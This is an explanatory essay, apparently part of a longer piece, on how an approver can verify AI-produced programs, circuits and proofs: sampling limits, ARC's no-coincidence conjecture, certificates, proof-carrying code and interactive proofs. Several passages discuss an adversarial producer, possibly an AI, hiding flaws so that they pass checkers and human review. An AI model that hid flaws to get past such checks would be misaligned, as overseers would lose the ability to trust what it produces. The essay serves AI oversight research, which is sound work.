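With a small change to the construction, Yao's conclusion is right in one sense. If the system takes one extra input bit and always fails when that bit is 1, its error rate is exactly 1/2 when the formula is a tautology and slightly more when it isn't. Deciding whether the rate is at most 1/2 is therefore coNP-hard. But the hard part is distinguishing 50% from a tiny amount over 50%, which no approver needs to do. Random tests work because they leave borderline cases undecided.

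### Error rates too small to test

Yao also makes a stronger, separate point that high-stakes uses need error rates too small to test. Under the 3/ε rule, an approver needs about 3N tests with no failures to show that a system averages at most one failure in N uses.

Yao's example is an AI that makes 1,000 decisions per second. At an error rate of 10^−9, it fails every 11.6 days on average, and testing for that rate at the same speed takes 35 days. Such testing is feasible if a program can judge the decisions. Limiting failures to one per century would take three centuries of tests, or a year on 300 copies. But if an expert needs an hour to judge each output, the three billion tests in the 35-day run would take about 1.5 million working years.

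Testing alone usually can't justify trust in a system whose first failure would be a catastrophe, especially since realistic test cases for rare disasters are hard to obtain. This limit comes from sampling, not coNP-hardness, and would still apply to an approver who could only run the system and watch, even if P equaled NP.

An approver who can inspect an AI's internals may do much better than one who can only sample its outputs. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs, while estimating each condition separately takes about three million in total. This works only if the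 conditions are independent. If they have a common cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million.

### An explanation instead of a proof

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman (2025) asks whether helpful structure of this kind always exists. The idea comes from Timothy Gowers, who holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

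Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A failure is an input that ends in n zeros and whose output does too. The surprising property, P, is that the circuit has no failures. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each of these million inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing, so we would expect about 1,024 failures. The chance of none is less than 1 in 10^444. Some circuits do have property P. The one that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns the n zeros at the end of an input into ones.

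Random tests can't detect the property when n is large. With n = 100, a typical random circuit fails on about one in 10^30 relevant inputs, so it passes every random test anyone could run, just as a flawless circuit does.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that some polynomial-time verifier, given a circuit and an explanation string, behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property P, some explanation of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
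- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no explanation does.

An explanation is weaker than a certificate, because the verifier may accept some circuits that fail. Neyman describes a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. We expect one failure among the settings of those 2n bits, and the chance of no failures is about 37%. A verifier that accepts "the first n bits don't change" as an explanation is wrong about the other 63% of such circuits.

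### Why the conjecture could survive if NP differs from coNP

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. To see why, take any formula on n bits and build a reversible circuit with three n-bit inputs x, y and z. The circuit changes nothing if x satisfies the formula, and flips every bit of z if it doesn't. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros only if x satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. (Neyman's footnote has "satisfiable" here, which is a slip.)

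If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, its explanations would be short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, and NP would equal coNP, which the Center's researchers don't believe. But their verifier may accept every circuit built from a formula in this way, whether or not it has P, because such circuits are a tiny share of random ones. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, they explain that the verifier only has to detect some structure that could give a circuit the property. It could begin by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit with an unusual mix.

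Therefore, only circuits that have the property and still look random to every such verifier could refute the conjecture. Aaronson suspects that these exist. He thinks that when a circuit or network has such an unlikely property, the default may be that it does so for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Some commenters on Neyman's post object that many mathematical facts are true for no reason at all. The Center replies that it expects reasons only for facts too unlikely to arise by chance anywhere among the available circuits. This is a good reply if random circuits behave like random permutations. With n = 100, Neyman's recipe can produce fewer than 2^(40 million) random circuits, while the chance that a random permutation has the property is about e^(−10^30).

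The evidence so far is thin. Neyman reports that small random circuits with the property have very obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find. A 2025 post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that under an extra assumption the 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible share, though the verifier may become exponentially slower. The post leans toward the view that the conjecture is false, but notes that refuting it would prove that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP. Neyman doubts that anyone can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics either, so an approver shouldn't wait for an answer.

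Another version concerns neural networks, where a failure is an input that makes all the outputs negative. Dunbar and Aaronson's *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) works out when this version makes sense, but leaves the question open. In random networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs become uncorrelated only if the function in each unit averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. ReLU meets this condition only after about 0.4 is subtracted from it.

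The Alignment Research Center has since moved to the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as efficiently as sampling would. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder, and in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of the Center's researchers calls many of the ideas for finding and using their structure "half-baked" and says the Center doesn't fully understand a single nontrivial example. Most cryptographers also believe that a producer can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. The Center hopes to get around this by recording structure during training, but an approver who receives only the finished network can't do that.

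Even a proof of the conjecture would leave an approver with two problems. A short explanation may exist that no one can find. And the 99% refers to random circuits, so it doesn't limit how often the verifier would accept flawed circuits that a producer designed to pass.

### Trusting a cipher

Cryptographers approve artifacts with neither a proof nor a measured failure rate. Nobody has proved that the AES cipher has no fast attack. The US standards agency chose it in 2000 after a public contest in which rival teams attacked each other's designs, and people trust it because nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher. Some other schemes come with a proof that breaking them is as hard as another problem, such as factoring large numbers. Trust in such a scheme then depends on factoring being hard, which people believe because long efforts to do it quickly have failed.

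This evidence covers the case that random tests miss, since cryptanalysts choose their inputs and look for the weakest point. But it doesn't provide an error rate, and a new attack can suddenly invalidate it. SIKE, an encryption scheme, survived nearly five years of a later contest before two researchers broke it in 2022 with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core.

Ciphers earn this trust under conditions that most AI-made artifacts don't meet. Many experts study one fixed design for years, they can gain a reputation by breaking it, and anyone can confirm that an attack works. Experts can't give that much attention to every circuit when an AI system submits a thousand new ones a week. The comparison fits better for something fixed that many people rely on, such as a shared software library.

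An approver could have people and other AI systems attack an important artifact for a few weeks. If they find no flaw, that is good evidence that the artifact has none only if they would probably have found any that existed. The approver can measure this by planting flaws in similar artifacts and counting how many the attackers find, although a capable producer may hide flaws better than the approver can.

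## Can the approver reject whatever it cannot check?

The approver can reject whatever it cannot check if it is willing to lose some good artifacts. If its checker is sound and it rejects everything that lacks a proof, it makes no false approvals. Hard instances, even ones an adversary designs, then cause only false rejections. The rule also moves work to the producer, which has to find a proof or a simpler design. People disagree about how much this helps, partly because they mean different things by "check".

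### Sending unclear programs back

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example of something easier to make than to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

One side replies in the comments that this is no obstacle to delegating work. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. If you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, you can tell the programmer to try again.

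The other side answers that checking gets hard when a claim covers all inputs and somebody is trying to fool you. An adversary would look for a flawed program that seems clear to both the checker and the person using it, rather than submit an obvious borderline case.

The optimists accept that such tricks are possible, but expect somebody else, perhaps another AI, to be able to point them out. One commenter who looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, reports that laypeople could recognize the tricks quickly once they knew where to look. The pessimists object that we would rarely notice a trick that is hard to recognize even when somebody explains it, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. The optimists reply that people could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that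 in software a working attack proves the flaw is real.

This part of the argument is about confirming flaws, which is easier than confirming that there are none. As another commenter points out, you can fix every problem an AI reports and still have no reason to believe that none are left.

Another comment comes closer to a solution. In complexity theory, verifying a claim means checking a proof of it, and the halting program came without one. If a proof is supplied but is too hard to check, the approver can send back both the program and the proof. Requiring a proof addresses the worry about adversaries better than requiring "clear" programs, because a flawed program can look clear to a person, while a valid proof covers every input. An adversary would have to attack the proof checker or the specification instead.

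Some systems already reject what they cannot check. Most websites accept a simpler format instead of raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece of HTML is harmless. Linux checks eBPF programs, which run inside the core of the operating system, before loading them. It follows a program's possible paths to confirm that it ends and touches only permitted memory, and rejects the program if this requires examining more than a million instructions. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite correct code to get it accepted, and attackers have exploited bugs in the checker.

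The same reply works against broader claims that nobody can verify AI systems. Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute, and some researchers have concluded from it that nobody could show a superintelligent system to be safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research center CSER, answers that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers write programs that they can reason about. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that people can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations, though those systems might not be capable enough to be useful.

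### What the producer can hand over

A producer that knows why its artifact is correct can often pass on that knowledge with little effort. One of Wentworth's commenters mentions semiprimes, which are products of two primes. Nobody knows a fast way to recognize a large semiprime, but whoever made one by multiplying two primes can provide those primes, and a computer can quickly confirm that they are prime.

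For SAT, the usual certificate format is DRAT, a list of clauses that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can make true. The checker tests most lines by assuming that the clause is false and following the values this forces. For the four clauses used earlier to explain CDCL, the list can be just (a) followed by the empty clause. Assuming a = 0 forces b = 1, which makes (a or not b) false, so (a) must hold. The checker works without guessing any values, and its running time is polynomial in the length of the formula and the list.

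DRAT also lets the producer define new variables, which allow short refutations even of the pigeonhole formulas that CDCL cannot solve efficiently. A producer can therefore get a correct artifact approved by supplying a proof that the approver's solver could not have found.

The main drawback of certificates is their length. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a refutation of about 200 terabytes. Unless NP equals coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate in any format.

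Proof-carrying code, which George Necula presented in 1997, applies the idea to programs from strangers:

1. The approver publishes a safety policy, such as "the program reads only its own memory".
2. The producer submits a program and a proof.
3. The approver's own tool reads the program and works out a formula that must hold if the program is to obey the policy.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes exactly that formula.

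The third step stops a producer from submitting a valid proof about a different program. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Lean plays the same role for mathematics. Suppose an AI system submits 100 manuscripts, but only 60 come with Lean proofs. An approver who requires a Lean proof would accept at most those 60, and only after mathematicians confirmed that the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims. The other 40 would have to wait, even if they were correct.

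### Questions instead of a long proof

Around 1990 theorists found that an approver can become convinced that a formula is unsatisfiable without reading a refutation. The approver asks the producer a series of random questions, and if the formula is satisfiable, the producer will almost certainly give a wrong answer.

Take the formula (x) AND (not x or y) AND (not y), which has no solution. We can turn it into a polynomial that is 1 when an assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it doesn't:

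P(x, y) = x · [1 − x(1 − y)] · (1 − y)

Adding P over all four assignments counts the solutions, and the producer claims that the total is 0. The exchange goes like this:

1. The producer adds P(x, 0) and P(x, 1) and sends the result, x − x². The approver confirms that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. The approver picks a random number, say x = 5. The polynomial gives −20, so the producer now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
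3. The producer sends P(5, y), which is 5(5y − 4)(1 − y). Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −20 and 0, as required.
4. The approver picks y = 3. The producer's polynomial gives −110, and the approver gets the same number by putting x = 5 and y = 3 into the original P.

Now drop the clause (not y), so that x = y = 1 is a solution. The correct polynomial in the first step becomes 2x − x², and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. A producer that still claims there are no solutions has to send a different polynomial, but two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two numbers. If the approver chooses from a billion billion numbers, the lie almost certainly turns into another false claim in the next round. In the last step, the approver calculates the true value and sees the mismatch. (The real protocol keeps only remainders after division by a large prime, so that the numbers don't grow.)

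The approver's work is polynomial in the size of the formula, even if every refutation is exponentially long. So coNP-hardness mainly limits an approver who works alone. A powerful enough producer could convince the approver of any true "no flaw" claim that can be written as a formula, but the producer might need exponential time to answer the approver's questions.

The early protocols were impractical because the producer ran far slower than an ordinary solver. In 2023 Eszter Couillard, Philipp Czerner, Javier Esparza and Rupak Majumdar built a version around binary decision diagrams, which are compressed truth tables. Answering the approver's questions added only linear overhead to the producer's ordinary computation. The approver's running time was negligible, and the chance of accepting a false claim was at most one in ten billion. Modern SAT solvers don't use these diagrams, so in 2024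 Czerner, Esparza and Krasotin published a protocol for the old Davis–Putnam resolution procedure. Neither version covers conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which is what most approvers would want.

| Evidence | What the approver runs | What the approver still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| DRAT refutation | a proof checker | the translation of the artifact into a formula |
| proof-carrying code | a formula generator and a proof checker | the generator and its model of the processor |
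| Lean proof | Lean's core checker | the match between the formal statement and the intended claim |
| interactive protocol | a little arithmetic in each round | the translation, and random choices that the producer can't predict |

In every row, the approver also relies on the specification, the checking program and the hardware it runs on.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* extends the approach to programming tasks that people describe partly in ordinary language, with a capable but inscrutable AI system as the producer. The calculation above doesn't apply to these tasks, because it depends on turning the whole task into an exact polynomial.

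### Building for the checker

None of this helps if the producer doesn't know why its artifact works either. *Design, Implement and Verify* argues that people can't verify a finished "blob", so they have to work on verification while they design and build it. "Can't" is too strong, since checkers settle many questions about finished neural networks, but there is good evidence that planning for verification early helps.

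Kai Xiao and colleagues tested this on neural networks in 2018. They trained the networks to have more weights of zero and fewer ReLU units that could switch between their two cases within the region of interest. The zeros alone made some intractable checks feasible, and the steadier units made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Relusplitter does the opposite to the networks in VNN-COMP, and the contrast shows how much the producer's choices matter.

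Proving ordinary software correct used to take a great deal of work. The team behind seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, needed roughly 20 person-years for the proof and its tools, or about half a working day per line. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. AutoVerus, published in 2025, uses language models to write proofs for Rust programs that already have a specification. It succeeded on more than 90% of 150 small tasks, more than half of them within 30 seconds or three calls to the model. These programs are tiny compared with seL4, so the results don't show how much work a verified kernel would take today, but the work per proof has clearly fallen a lot for simple code.

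### A trilemma that claims too much

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a certification procedure can have any two of three properties, but not all three: soundness (it never certifies a misaligned system), completeness (it certifies every aligned one), and tractability (it runs in polynomial time). An approver that rejects whatever it cannot check keeps soundness and tractability but gives up completeness.

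The preprint supports this with two theorems. One combines the hardness of checking ReLU networks with Rice's theorem, and its conclusion is standard if P differs from NP. The other is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. A fast procedure can test only finitely many inputs, so some aligned system and some misaligned one behave identically on every input tested. A sound procedure must therefore reject both.

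This works for a procedure that can only run the system and watch. But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself, and a checker that reads the system can learn things that no set of tests would reveal. In the preprint's running example, a system outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A checker that can read θ needs only one comparison. A checker that can't read θ could still test the input 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. The preprint's lower bound avoids this because the limit on θ is chosen after the tests.

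The second theorem, which is argued from test inputs, does not cover checkers that read the network. If it did, it would prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. If P equaled NP, a fast program could correctly decide, for every ReLU network, whether the output ever crosses a given limit in a bounded region, and the theorem would rule that program out.

Agarwal also trained a network with 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs, then tried to prove that it did with simple interval bounds. The method certified boxes that covered up to 49% of the square. For the whole square, it could guarantee only a minimum output of 0.0002. Agarwal presents this as the gap that the second theorem predicts, but interval bounds get looser as the box grows, and a checker could tighten them by splitting the square into smaller boxes. The network was also only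 95% accurate on a grid of points, so the claim about the whole square might be false.

The remaining limit is the familiar one on checkers that have to handle every possible network. An approver who can send artifacts back doesn't need that kind of completeness, only enough useful artifacts that come with proofs. Agarwal also sensibly advises that a safety claim should state which property its makers gave up and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. This advice doesn't depend on the second theorem.

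### The price of demanding proof

The most obvious drawback is that some useful work never gets approved. For 18% of the Dafny tasks and 73% of the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark, none of the nine models produced a program that a strict approver would have accepted. Some of the rejected programs were probably correct. Newer models will do better, and producers have a reason to favor provable designs if rejected work earns them nothing, but an approver with a deadline next month can't count on either.

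The artifacts that pass may be simpler or slower. A multiplier that adds its rows one after another is easier to verify than one optimized for speed. Verified artifacts aren't always slower, since the verified kernel seL4 was about as fast as comparable unverified ones. Still, the loss is likely to be largest where producers compete over small differences in performance.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, makes the stronger objection that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. That seems right for recognizing faces or holding a conversation, where nobody can write a full specification anyway. The objection matters much less for programs, circuits and proofs, because the AI system can do the difficult searching and still submit an ordinary program with a proof.

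Checking a trained model may also take more work than training it. *Most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification* suggests that worst-case guarantees can require orders of magnitude more queries to the model or the specification than training does. A commenter replying in the same discussion doubts that this holds in general. If the required property is easy to satisfy and the behavior is hard to learn, verification might add little to the work of training.

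A company that waits for proofs can lose customers to a competitor that skips the check, but this depends on who controls access. Everybody who wants to run an eBPF program inside Linux has to satisfy the same checker, so nobody gains by refusing. A single buyer of AI-written software has much less power, because the producer can sell to someone else. Rejection by default would probably work across a whole market only if a regulator, an insurer or a few very large buyers insisted on it.

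The hardest losses to reduce come from specifications that leave out something important. Wentworth returns to this problem in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which describes a disagreement with Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, which would make it reasonable to delegate alignment research to AI. Several commenters dispute that description of Christiano's view. Wentworth thinks most goods in an ordinary house are bad in ways buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to improve them. For example, a chair can meet every requirement the buyer thought of and still cause a sore neck after a few hours.

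Requiring a proof doesn't remove this problem. In one comment's example, an AI system submits a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for you. Even if you can check every step, you can't tell whether the assumptions describe what you want. Wentworth adds that a single property can block delegation if our survival depends on it and we can't verify it. Another commenter correctly objects that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem, so complexity classes don't apply to it. This means that solving coNP-hard problems quickly wouldn't help, and neither would demanding certificates.

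Rejecting whatever cannot be checked is more practical for some artifacts than for others. When an AI system speeds up an existing program or shrinks an existing circuit, the old version can serve as most of the specification, and an approver can reject any new version that lacks a proof of equivalence without losing much. For a new application, specifying exactly what it should do may take as much work as writing the code. An approver could still demand proof that the application never leaks a password, but would have to judge the rest in some other way.
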